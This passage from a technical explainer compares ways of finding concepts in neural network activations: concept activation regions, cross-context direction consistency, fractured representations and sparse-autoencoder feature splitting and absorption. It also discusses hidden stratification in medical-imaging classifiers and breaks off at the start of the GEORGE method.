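*ρ*(*h*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *κ*(*h*, *p*ᵢ) − (1/*N*) Σᵢ *κ*(*h*, *q*ᵢ)

where the *p*ᵢ are the activations of *N* examples with the concept and the *q*ᵢ are those of *N* examples without it. The kernel *κ* measures how close two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−*γ*²‖*h* − *h*′‖²), where a larger *γ* makes the similarity fall off faster with distance.

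With *γ* = 1 and one example of each animal, the density at the tiger's corner is

½(1 + e⁻⁸) − ½(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48

The density is also 0.48 at the zebra's corner, −0.48 at the lion's and the cow's, and zero in the middle. Its sign therefore separates the striped animals from the other two, which no straight line can do.

Calculating the density requires comparing each new activation with every example. To save time, Crabbé and van der Schaar use the same kernel to train a support vector classifier, whose boundary depends on only some of the examples. The part of the space on the concept's side of the boundary is the concept activation region. The TCAR score of a class is the share of its photographs whose activations fall in this region, so it would be 1 for zebras and 0 for cows in the example.

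Crabbé and van der Schaar compared kernel classifiers with linear ones on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of 200 bird species. Each classifier learned from 200 examples with a concept and 200 without. On new examples, the kernel classifiers were substantially more accurate, especially in the deeper layers. In the penultimate layer of the bird network, they averaged 93 per cent accuracy over 112 concepts such as wing colour. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest that linear classifiers do relatively well in earlier layers because these have more dimensions, which makes it easier to separate two small sets of examples with a flat boundary.

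TCAR scores also matched how often a concept really occurs in each class better than TCAV scores did:

| Data | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

This comparison favours TCAR because a TCAV score isn't meant to measure how often a concept occurs. American crows don't have yellow wings, but yellow could still affect the network's score for "American crow". A TCAR score of 1 shows that the concept is present in the class's activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

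### The cost of a flexible boundary

A region flexible enough to include both tigers and zebras can also include groups that have nothing in common. A kernel classifier could draw a region around tigers and teapots, as long as the network separates both from everything else.

This affects the results above because Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts that go with particular classes. A handwritten 0 has a loop and a 1 doesn't, so a classifier for "loop" could succeed by learning which digits are labeled as having loops. They checked the significance of their classifiers with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of individual examples. Shuffling breaks up the classes, so the test can't rule out this explanation. A better control would use made-up concepts that combine random classes. If a classifier for "tiger or teapot" is as accurate as one for "striped", the region found for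 "striped" isn't evidence of a concept.

Regions also have practical drawbacks. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the time to compute a region grows with the square of the number of random examples, while the time for a linear vector grows only in proportion to that number. The kernel can overfit. On the digits, one kernel classified every training example correctly but was less accurate than the Gaussian kernel on new examples.

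A region has no single direction that a researcher could add to an activation to strengthen the concept. The gradient of the density can provide a local direction, but that direction varies across the region and might even be opposite at the tiger's and zebra's corners.

### Whether a direction carries over

Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether a change such as going from two to three in number has the same direction in an encoder's representations of different kinds of picture. The encoders include models trained with class labels, with images alone, and with images paired with text. The ten concept families are number, age, object identity, and seven properties such as cleanliness, wetness and ripeness.

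Ideally, the two pictures in each comparison would differ only in the number of objects, but real pictures of two and three fingers also differ in the hand, the pose and the lighting. To limit these differences, the researchers match each "two" with a "three" of the same kind, choosing the pairs that minimize the total distance between their activations. Subtracting the activations in each pair gives a difference vector.

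Direction consistency within one kind of picture is the average cosine between each difference vector and the mean of the others. Consistency between kinds is measured by comparing the difference vectors of one kind, say fingers, with the mean difference vector of another, say dots. In both cases, the baseline comes from differences between randomly chosen pictures.

The fragmentation score is the share of comparisons between kinds that are not significantly above this baseline. With dots, fingers, spheres and handwritten digits, there are 4 × 3 = 12 of these comparisons, because testing the dot direction on fingers differs from testing the finger direction on dots. Including the four comparisons within a kind, there are 16 tests, so each must reach a significance level of 0.05/16, or about 0.003.

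In the supervised encoder, a vision transformer trained with class labels, four of the 12 comparisons are significant. The other eight are not, so the score is 8/12 = 0.67. In CLIP, all 12 are significant and the score is 0. The counting results for five encoders are:

| Encoder | Training | Average consistency within a kind | Comparisons above the baseline | Consistency in those comparisons | Fragmentation score |
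|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer | Class labels | 0.50 | 4 of 12 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.67 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.54 | 6 of 12 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.50 |
| MAE | Images with hidden patches to fill in | 0.58 | 2 of 12 | 0.30 to 0.34 | 0.83 |
| CLIP | Images paired with text | 0.66 | 12 of 12 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0 |
| SigLIP | Images paired with text | 0.74 | 12 of 12 | 0.17 to 0.54 | 0 |

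The score counts significant comparisons regardless of their strength. MAE has the highest fragmentation score, yet its two significant comparisons, between dots and spheres, are stronger than any of CLIP's. CLIP's score of 0 likewise doesn't mean it has a single direction for "one more".

Imperfect matching lowers all the cosines in the table, including those within one kind of picture. Dividing each cosine between kinds by the consistency within the kind being tested roughly corrects for this and estimates the cosine between the two mean directions. For CLIP, these estimates average about 0.29, an angle of 73 degrees. For the supervised encoder, the highest is about 0.11, or 84 degrees. CLIP's directions are therefore more similar, but still far from being one direction.

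Some of the common component may reflect how much of the picture is covered rather than number. Three dots cover more of a picture than two dots of the same size, and the same is true of spheres. This might explain MAE's result, and changing the size of the dots without changing their number could test it. Handwritten digits are better evidence of a shared representation of number, because a 3 doesn't contain more objects than a 2. For digits, CLIP and SigLIP had significant results in both directions with every other kind of picture, while DINOv3 and MAE had none.

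### Results across concepts

Across the 46 encoders and ten concepts, 99.1 per cent of the tests within a kind of picture were significant, compared with 52.2 per cent of those between kinds. The results between kinds varied a great deal:

| Change | Significant within a kind | Significant between kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
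| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that directions carry over when the visual evidence stays the same. Wrinkles indicate age on both faces and hands, and a horse has much the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, but three fingers and a handwritten 3 look nothing alike. The inside and outside of a grocery store also share few visual features, so they may be more like the fingers and the handwritten 3 than like the horses.

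The number of pictures also affects these percentages. Wetness had only 30 pictures for each value in each kind, compared with about 151 for the animals, so a weak common direction was harder to detect. The small number of pictures can't be the whole explanation, because "foggy to sunny" also had 30 and did much better.

For every concept, encoders with more consistent directions within each kind of picture also tended to have more consistent directions between kinds. The rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.89 and was 0.68 for the step from two to three. Poorly matched pairs lower both measures, which probably explains some of this relationship. But the difference between CLIP and the supervised encoder remains after the rough correction above, so poor matching doesn't seem to be the full explanation. Sonthalia and colleagues don't claim that stronger directions within each kind eliminate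 the fragmentation.

In a more practical test, they used a direction from one kind of picture to classify another, and encoders whose directions were more consistent across kinds were more accurate. They first had to find the midpoint between the two values in the new kind, using five pictures of each value. This is necessary because two groups can share a direction but need different thresholds. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 for two dots and 8 for three dots, but 0 for the digit 2 and 3 for the digit 3. The output rises by 3 in both cases, but a threshold of 6.5 that works for the dots would classify both digits as "two".

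To apply the method to a split class, an analyst needs a comparison that makes sense in each group. For grocery stores, one could compare their shopfronts with bakery shopfronts and their interiors with bakery interiors. If the two difference vectors point in similar directions, the network represents the difference between a grocery store and a bakery similarly in both views, however far apart the shopfronts and interiors are. If they don't, how the network distinguishes the two kinds of shop depends on the view.

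### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues study how a network carries out a computation, not where its activations lie. They call a representation fractured if the network has separate mechanisms for the same ability, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. They call it entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees behind them. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce both problems. The ideal alternative is a "unified factored" representation, with one mechanism for each ability and no interference between them.

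A concept can be fractured in this sense even if its activations don't split. Suppose one set of neurons recognises grocery shopfronts, another recognises produce aisles, and both send their output to the same "grocery store" neuron. That neuron provides a common direction, so a test of the later layer would find no fragmentation, even though the network uses two separate mechanisms to recognise grocery stores.

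Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every position draws the whole picture. Recording a hidden neuron's activation at every position produces a picture of what that neuron contributes.

Some of these networks evolved on Picbreeder, a website where users repeatedly chose which pictures would produce the next generation. Kumar and colleagues took a network that draws a skull and converted it to an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from random weights to draw the same skull, using gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step. After 100,000 steps, the two pictures looked identical.

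In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides of the skull don't become symmetrical until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture. Images of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results.

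The trained network looked only slightly more organised when Kumar and colleagues examined combinations of neurons, using the directions of greatest variation in each layer. They also changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of units, and the skull still became distorted. These results suggest that the disorder isn't just a result of examining individual neurons, so the comparison is good evidence that two networks can produce the same output in very different ways.

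### From a drawn skull to large models

Large models may have the same problem, but this is much less certain. Kumar and colleagues give examples of models applying an ability in one context but not in another. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. An image generator that OpenAI released in March 2025 could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one.

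These failures could come from separate mechanisms for each context or from a single mechanism that works less well with unfamiliar inputs. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues accept that it may have acquired a unified procedure for counting, but point out that its separate mechanisms may just cover more cases. The skull shows that the second explanation is possible. Success at a task therefore can't count against the hypothesis, and testing it requires looking inside the model.

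The skull result may not extend to image classifiers. The trained network had to reproduce one picture and saw every pixel of it, so it could learn each side separately without making errors. A network that learns from many skulls might benefit more from representing their symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they note that convolutional networks and transformers reuse weights in ways that could reduce or worsen fracturing. They expect fracturing to persist where data are sparse. If they are right, a rare sub-concept, such as an interior view in a class of mostly exteriors, would be a sensible place to look for it.

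The evolved networks are also an unusual standard of comparison. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that evidence for unified representations is limited because people guided the process that produced the Picbreeder images. These people may well have favoured symmetrical pictures and networks whose small changes made sense to them.

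Do and colleagues also found that gradient descent can produce more orderly representations in such networks. They repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer and retrained the rest, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and gave it clearer, more symmetrical features. To measure the effect, they changed each weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Their method scored above zero on all three test pictures, where three standard methods of removing weights scored zero. The improvement depended on a suitable number of layers, which varied between pictures. They tested only simple layered networks, because nobody yet knows what the ideal representation looks like in a convolutional network or a transformer.

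In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead. They added a second network that learns to compress the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when its activations were hard to compress. With this penalty, a network trained to draw the butterfly developed much more regular features. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who helped propose the original hypothesis, also worked on this paper, so they evidently don't think gradient descent inevitably causes fracturing.

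They also tested the penalty on a small transformer that learned division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with remainders. This transformer reached 99 per cent accuracy on new problems in about one twelfth as many training steps as one without the penalty. This suggests that regular representations can help a network generalise sooner. But the other transformer eventually solved the problems too, and neither experiment involved recognising photographs.

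A follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), compares evolved and trained networks with identical outputs. It links the more orderly representations to an advantage in later learning, where networks often lose old abilities as they acquire new ones. It uses Picbreeder networks again, so it adds evidence that representations matter, but not that large models have fractured ones.

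Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, argues that fragmentation is the default but unification can happen under the right conditions. He reasons that networks can fit the same data in many ways, training usually finds a patchwork solution first, and there is little pressure to unify it once the predictions are good enough. This fits the mixed results of Sonthalia and colleagues, although they examined only each encoder's final output, so they can't say which mechanisms produced it.

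### What would count as a missing concept

The methods look for different things, so the same network can pass one test and fail another. For two groups within a class, the relevant evidence would be:

| Test | Result that suggests there is no common concept | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vector | A vector trained on one group fails on the other, even with a new threshold | The boundary is curved, or there were too few examples |
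| Concept activation region | Even a kernel classifier can't tell new examples with the concept from new examples without it | The kernel is unsuitable, or the concept is clearer in another layer |
| Direction consistency | The difference vectors of the two groups are no more alike than random ones | The pairs are poorly matched, or the common direction is too weak to detect |
| Fractured representation | Separate parts of the network do the same job for each group | The parts do different jobs that happen to give the same result |

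The tests can give different results for the animals at the corners of the square. A region can include both tigers and zebras, so by that standard the network represents "striped". But the step from lion to tiger is (0, 2), while the step from cow to zebra is the opposite, (0, −2), so by the standard of Sonthalia and colleagues the concept is fragmented. Someone could use the region to find striped animals, but could not make the network treat every animal as striped by adding one vector to its activations, because the vector that works for lions would have the opposite effect on cows.

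Neither result shows whether the network detects the stripes of tigers and zebras with the same neurons. To find out, a researcher could silence the neurons that respond to stripes on tigers and check whether the network still distinguishes zebras from cows. If it does, it has another way to recognise zebras, which may be a second stripe detector or the shape of the animal. Repeating the test on pictures of zebras with their stripes removed would help show which.

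## Splits introduced by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can split a concept that the network represents as one. If its dictionary has separate entries for cinema interiors and façades, the split may be in the network's activations or only in the dictionary.

### How an SAE describes an activation

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a longer list of numbers *z*, one for each dictionary entry and most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its number and adds the results, which gives an approximation *x̂* of the original vector.

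To calculate *z*, the encoder first gives each entry a score, which is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs plus a constant. A ReLU SAE replaces negative scores with zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* highest scores. Training a ReLU SAE means adjusting the encoder and the directions to reduce

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *z*ᵢ

The first term is the error and the second is a penalty that keeps the list sparse. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by using longer directions and smaller entries. A TopK SAE doesn't need the penalty, since *k* already limits how many entries are nonzero.

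K-means assigns each activation to a single entry, the nearest centre. An SAE can combine several entries, so it can represent a red apple with "red" and "apple" and use "red" again for a car. Three entries that fire independently can produce eight combinations, so one can infer little about the number of groups from the number of entries.

An entry doesn't have to match a human concept either. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and compare it with the set on which an entry fires. They trained SAEs on activations of the encoder DINOv3 for ten ImageNet classes. In one ReLU SAE, the best single entry for "tench" had an F1 score of 0.446, where 1 means the entry fires on all the tench and nothing else. Requiring five entries to fire together raised the score to 0.768, so the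 lack of a good single "tench" entry didn't mean that the network had no concept of a tench.

### Splitting and absorption with dogs

Suppose a layer has three neurons. The first outputs 4 for every dog, the second outputs 3 for labradors, and the third outputs 3 for poodles. A labrador has the activation (4, 3, 0) and a poodle has (4, 0, 3). The network represents both what the two breeds share and how they differ.

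A small dictionary may have room for only one dog entry. The best direction for that entry lies midway between the breeds and reproduces every dog as about (4, 1.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 4.5.

With more room, the dictionary can have a separate entry for each breed. An entry with the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) reproduces a labrador exactly with a total of 5, and one with the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6) does the same for a poodle. One entry for each neuron, "dog", "labrador" and "poodle", would also reproduce a labrador exactly, but with 4 on the first entry and 3 on the second, for a total of 7. Training therefore favours two breed entries and no general one. Researchers call it feature splitting when a larger dictionary replaces a broad entry with several narrower ones.

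Now add dogs of other breeds, with the activation (4, 0, 0). A "dog" entry is useful again, but it's still cheaper if it doesn't fire for labradors and poodles:

| Photograph | If "dog" fires for every dog | Total | If "dog" is silent for the two breeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other breed | "dog" 4 | 4 | "dog" 4 | 4 |
| Labrador | "dog" 4, "labrador" 3 | 7 | "labrador" 5 | 5 |
| Poodle | "dog" 4, "poodle" 3 | 7 | "poodle" 5 | 5 |

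A ReLU encoder can easily do this. If the score for "dog" is the first neuron's output minus twice the sum of the other two outputs, it is 4 for other breeds and −2 for labradors and poodles. The ReLU sets the negative score to zero, so the narrow entries have absorbed the general one. Sorting the photographs by their strongest entry would produce three groups, although the first neuron responds identically to all of them. The pictures that activate "dog" most would still all show dogs, so an analyst looking only at those would not notice that the entry is inactive for labradors and poodles.

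In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect and studied it in language models. They first built artificial data from four known features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only with another.

In a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, one entry fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", which had its own entry. Switching off the "short" entry strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the entry's direction that represented "starts with S". The model was evidently still using the general concept, even though the general entry did not fire.

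Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those that used fewer entries at a time.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) also gives a mathematical reason to expect this, by proving that an optimal dictionary never contains an entry that fires only while another entry is active. If "dog" fired for every dog, "Labrador" would be such an entry. Splitting is therefore not evidence that a network lacks a general concept. The proof covers an idealised SAE with the sum penalty above, but Chanin and colleagues also observed absorption in TopK SAEs.

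Zhang and colleagues doubt that the absorbing entries are usually subtypes of the general one. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the entry that best matched initial S missed 682 of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that start with S. Of these, 306 activated an entry for the fragment "st", which also fired on "estanding". The two entries overlapped, but neither contained the other. Similarly, a "labrador" entry in a vision model might also fire on yellow cushions. Checking everything an entry fires on, including photographs from other classes, can help show whether it is a sub-concept.

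### Fragments of one object

In a vision model, an SAE can also use different entries for neighbouring patches of the same object. The map of a "dog" entry may then have holes in the middle of the dog. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, attribute this partly to the training objective, which is a sum over separate patches:

Σᵢ [‖*h*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ‖² + *λR*(*z*ᵢ)]

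Here *h*ᵢ is the activation of patch *i*, *x̂*ᵢ is its reconstruction, and *R*(*z*ᵢ) is the penalty on its list of entries. Shuffling the patches, and moving each list along with its patch, only changes the order in which the terms are added, so the objective has the same value for a coherent dog as for the same patches scattered at random.

In terms of probability, minimising the objective is equivalent to finding the most probable lists under a prior assumption about which lists are likely. Because the penalty is a sum over patches, the assumed probability is a product over patches, *p*(*z*₁)*p*(*z*₂)…, which implies that the patches are independent. Real patches are not independent, since Mencattini and colleagues found that in DINOv2 a patch's true neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same photograph.

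This shows that the objective doesn't discourage fragments, but not that it causes them. An ordinary SAE will usually choose similar entries for two neighbouring patches if their activations are almost the same. Mencattini and colleagues mention a second cause. With only a few entries per patch, pieces of a concept may reproduce the activations better than the whole concept does.

Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, divides the list for each patch into two parts. It estimates a smooth part from the neighbouring patches without looking at the patch itself, then uses a local part to explain what remains. On a photograph of a thin pole in front of a wall, the smooth part would ideally describe the wall and the local part the pole. Training penalises differences between neighbours in the smooth part:

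Σ *w*ᵢⱼ ‖*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ‖²

where *s*ᵢ is the smooth part for patch *i* and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between patches *i* and *j*. A second penalty encourages contrast in the local part.

In a row of four patches, each with one active entry of strength 1 and links of weight 1 between immediate neighbours, the penalty is 0 if the same entry is active in all four. It is 2 if one entry is active in the left two patches and another in the right two, and 6 if the two entries alternate. An ordinary SAE has no such penalty, so its loss is no lower for the first arrangement if all three reproduce the activations equally well.

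### How well the spatial remedy works

Mencattini and colleagues first tested Spatial-SAE on artificial data with known concepts, running 300 matched comparisons for each of four types of SAE. Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better in an average of 288 of the 300 comparisons per type, ranging from 257 for ReLU to all 300 for TopK.

But the comparison gave Spatial-SAE an advantage, because it received the smooth and local parts of the artificial activations separately, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. In a related test with TopK, an SAE given the separate parts beat the ordinary SAE in at least 98 per cent of 159 settings, even without the new penalties. Weak penalties improved the results further in 91 to 96 per cent of settings, and strong ones did so less often.

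The test on DINOv2 is fairer because both kinds of SAE received the same activations. It used ADE20K, a set of photographs in which annotators labelled every pixel. For each label, the researchers found the entry whose map best matched the labelled area and divided its F1 score by that of a linear classifier trained on the same activations. A normalised F1 of 100 would mean that a single entry did as well as the classifier. The table shows the TopK results for three limits on the number of active entries:

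| Entries per patch | Ordinary SAE: variation reproduced | Ordinary SAE: normalised F1 | Spatial-SAE: variation reproduced | Spatial-SAE: normalised F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0 | 45.1% | 67.0 |
| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5 | 52.4% | 65.4 |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6 | 61.1% | 61.0 |

In the main comparison, with 16 entries, normalised F1 rose from 57.5 to 65.4, but the share of variation reproduced fell from 70.4 to 52.4 per cent. Spatial-SAE needs 64 entries to match the 61.1 per cent that an ordinary SAE reproduces with eight, and its advantage in F1 then shrinks to three points. The loss in reproduction was greatest for fine spatial detail, so a thin tow bar might be harder to find than the side of a caravan.

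Labelled areas are also an imperfect standard. If the network uses separate detectors for a dog's ears and fur, a single entry that covers the whole dog matches the label better but describes the network less accurately. Spatial-SAE is useful for testing whether a scattered map comes from the ordinary objective, but its smoother map isn't necessarily the true one.

### What the narrow entries represent

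Feature splitting has several competing explanations. The narrow entries may be the network's real concepts, which a small dictionary has to merge, or they may be combinations of more general concepts, as in the dog example. Alternatively, the concept may vary continuously and the dictionary may cut it into pieces.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examine the third possibility. A manifold is a curved surface with few dimensions inside the larger activation space. If photographs of a caravan from every side had activations evenly spaced around a circle, a dictionary with 12 entries, spaced 30 degrees apart, could describe each photograph with one entry. No photograph would be more than 15 degrees from an entry, so the squared error would be at most sin² 15°, or 6.7 per cent of the activation's squared length. With 36 entries, the maximum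 would fall to 0.8 per cent. An analyst could report 12 kinds of caravan from the first dictionary and 36 from the second, although no gaps in the circle separate the photographs into kinds.

An SAE could represent a surface without splitting it by using a small, fixed group of entries for the whole surface and showing position by how strongly each one fires. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. In shattering, the opposite case, different entries cover separate regions. In dilution, which falls between the two, many entries cover overlapping regions and no small group accounts for the whole surface.

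The researchers looked for these cases in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using continuous concepts such as temperature, colour and age, and found that the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, which suggests that the positions in between are also meaningful representations.

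Five types of SAE mostly diluted these surfaces, needing many more entries to represent them than the surfaces had dimensions. When representing years, many SAEs had some entries that responded to the last digit and others that responded to the decade. A reader who saw only one of these entries would be unlikely to guess that it was part of a timeline.

This is good evidence that SAEs can split continuous concepts, but the researchers chose concepts that vary continuously, and they tested a language model. The result may not apply to visual concepts such as dog breeds or the two sides of a cinema door.

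Feature splitting doesn't show by itself which of the three explanations is right, because it would occur under all three. Dorrell shows why splitting continues as dictionaries grow. If two entries add up to an activation, a single entry pointing at that activation has a smaller total, just as 5 was smaller than 7 for the labrador. With an unlimited dictionary, the best solution gives every distinct direction in the data its own entry, except for activations so close to the centre that the penalty outweighs the benefit.

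Examples that fall between the narrow entries are more informative. Photographs of crosses between labradors and poodles, like the photographs of cinemas at dusk, could show whether activations move smoothly from one group to the other or stay near one of them.

A division in the network can also require separate dictionary entries. Each ReLU entry fires on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues show that if a combination of entries, all required to fire together, includes two points, it also includes everything on the straight line between them. Suppose that cinema façades are at 0 and interiors at 10 along some direction, with theatres at 5 and no other differences. No combination can then include all the cinemas and exclude the theatres. The façades and interiors need separate entries, so this split in the dictionary reflects the arrangement of the activations.

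### Separating the dictionary from the network

A first check is to train SAEs with several dictionary sizes and different limits on the number of active entries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the dictionary size, which the user chooses, from the unknown number of features in the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes stitching, a way to compare SAEs of different sizes. Stitching sorts the entries of a larger SAE into those that resemble entries in a smaller one, and so could be pieces of them, and those that represent something the smaller one missed.

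A larger dictionary will usually split a class into more entries, so the boundaries between entries matter more than their number. If larger dictionaries divide the inside and outside views of caravans more finely but rarely mix the two, that boundary is at least robust to dictionary size. If each size divides the photographs differently, the divisions are probably due more to the dictionary.

One can test for absorption by training a linear classifier for "dog" on the original activations and looking for dogs that it detects but the "dog" entry misses. If these are mostly labradors and a "labrador" entry fires on them, absorption is likely. Chanin and colleagues used a related test for ordinary splitting. They trained a classifier on the best entry, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an extra entry raised F1 by more than 0.03.

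Entries that cut up one surface are harder to recognise. Bhalla and colleagues found that similarity between entries' directions was a poor guide, and that which entries fire together was a better one. Their method estimates whether two entries fire together more or less often than expected, after accounting for all the others. Entries for different regions of a surface fire together much less often than expected, but so do entries for different dog breeds, such as labrador and poodle, because a dog is rarely both. The method can suggest which entries belong together, but it can't show that the concept between them is continuous.

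Another useful check is to retrain the SAE with other random seeds, which often shows that many entries don't recur. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 entries on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, and only 30 per cent of the entries were shared across seeds. Stability also depends heavily on the settings, such as how many entries can fire at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of entries were stable when 64 could fire at once, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256.

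An unstable entry can still reflect something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that such entries had little effect individually but often belonged to a low-dimensional region that reappeared in every run. Each run divided that region differently, as one might cut the circle of caravans at different angles. Comparing which photographs the entries group together is therefore better than looking for identical entries. Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the network itself contains a split, because training favors replacing "dog" with breeds in every run.

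The most direct check is to cluster the original activations, without the SAE, from the same layer and photographs. If clustering finds the same two groups and a gap separates them on new photographs, the SAE didn't create the split. If clustering finds no split, the SAE may have cut up a continuous range, or it may have found a real but small difference that variation in brightness or background obscures during clustering.

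The analyst can distinguish these with the same dip test on held-out photographs as for clusters. The line now runs from the average original activation of the photographs on which one entry fires to the same average for the other entry. The test should include photographs on which neither entry fires, because leaving them out could create a false gap, as an attribution filter can.

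## Checking whether the classifier fails on one of the groups

A classifier can have high average accuracy on a class and still do badly on one group within it. If it is 95 per cent accurate on 90 per cent of the photographs in a class and 50 per cent accurate on the rest, its accuracy on the class is 90.5 per cent. Its accuracy would also be 90.5 per cent if it got every photograph in the larger group right and only 5 per cent of those in the smaller one.

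The average also depends on the share of photographs in each group. If the two groups are equally common where the classifier is used, its accuracy there is 72.5 per cent, even though its accuracy on each group is unchanged.

A split matters in practice if accuracy differs between the groups, or if the classifier recognises one group by a shortcut, such as a watermark, that new photographs may not have.

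### Hidden stratification in medical images

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studies labels that cover several unrecognised subclasses, some of which a model handles much worse than others. Its clearest example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which is commonly treated with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray.

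They examined a convolutional network trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. Since 80 per cent of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients who were already being treated. The network did worse on untreated cases, which can be life-threatening.

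*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found the same pattern in CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model. CheXNet performed poorly on pneumothoraces without a tube and notably better as the proportion of cases with tubes increased.

Rarity is only one cause of such gaps. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also list inaccurate labels, subtle visual signs and misleading correlations such as the drain. One network detected 98.1 per cent of hip fractures overall but only 90.0 per cent of the subtle ones. In MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a network achieved an ROC-AUC of 0.98 on images with hardware, although these made up only 11 per cent of the abnormal cases. It did worst on degenerative joint disease (0.76), the most common subclass at 43 per cent. The original labels had marked only 60 per cent of those cases as abnormal,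 so the network had learned from many wrong labels.

### Searching with k-means

Since it took a radiologist to notice the drains, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested whether clustering could have pointed to them. For each class, they took these steps:

1. Collect the activations just before the output for all test images in the class.
2. Run k-means four times, with two, three, four and five groups.
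3. In each result, consider only groups of more than 100 images, and select the two with the largest difference in error rate.
4. From the four pairs, keep the one whose centres are furthest apart.

If the method works, the subclass should be much more common in one group of the pair than in the other:

| Class | Subclass | Share of the high-error group | Share of the low-error group |
|---|---|---|---|
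| Pneumothorax (CXR14) | With a drain | 17% | 84% |
| Abnormal (MURA) | With hardware | 29% | 26% |
| Abnormal (MURA) | Degenerative disease | 12% | 8% |

On CXR14, anyone comparing the two groups would probably have noticed the chest drains. On MURA, hardware and degenerative disease were each about equally common in the two groups, although the network performed very differently on these subclasses.

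The minimum size of 100 prevents extreme error rates from very small groups, but it also hides rare subclasses. Selecting the largest difference also exaggerates it. If the true error rate is 20 per cent in every group and k-means returns five groups of 100 images, the highest and lowest observed rates will differ by about 9 percentage points on average by chance alone. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which audits language models, treats subgroups found by searching for high error as candidates rather than confirmed findings.

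Confirming that a classifier fails on a group requires enough new images of that group. If the classifier gets 10 of 20 photographs right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 27 to 73 per cent. With 100 right out of 200, it runs from 43 to 57 per cent. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so a group that makes up a tenth of a class would have about five.

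### GEORGE: retraining for the worst cluster

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, developed GEORGE, a method that looks for weak subclasses and then trains a new classifier to do better on them:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the class labels.
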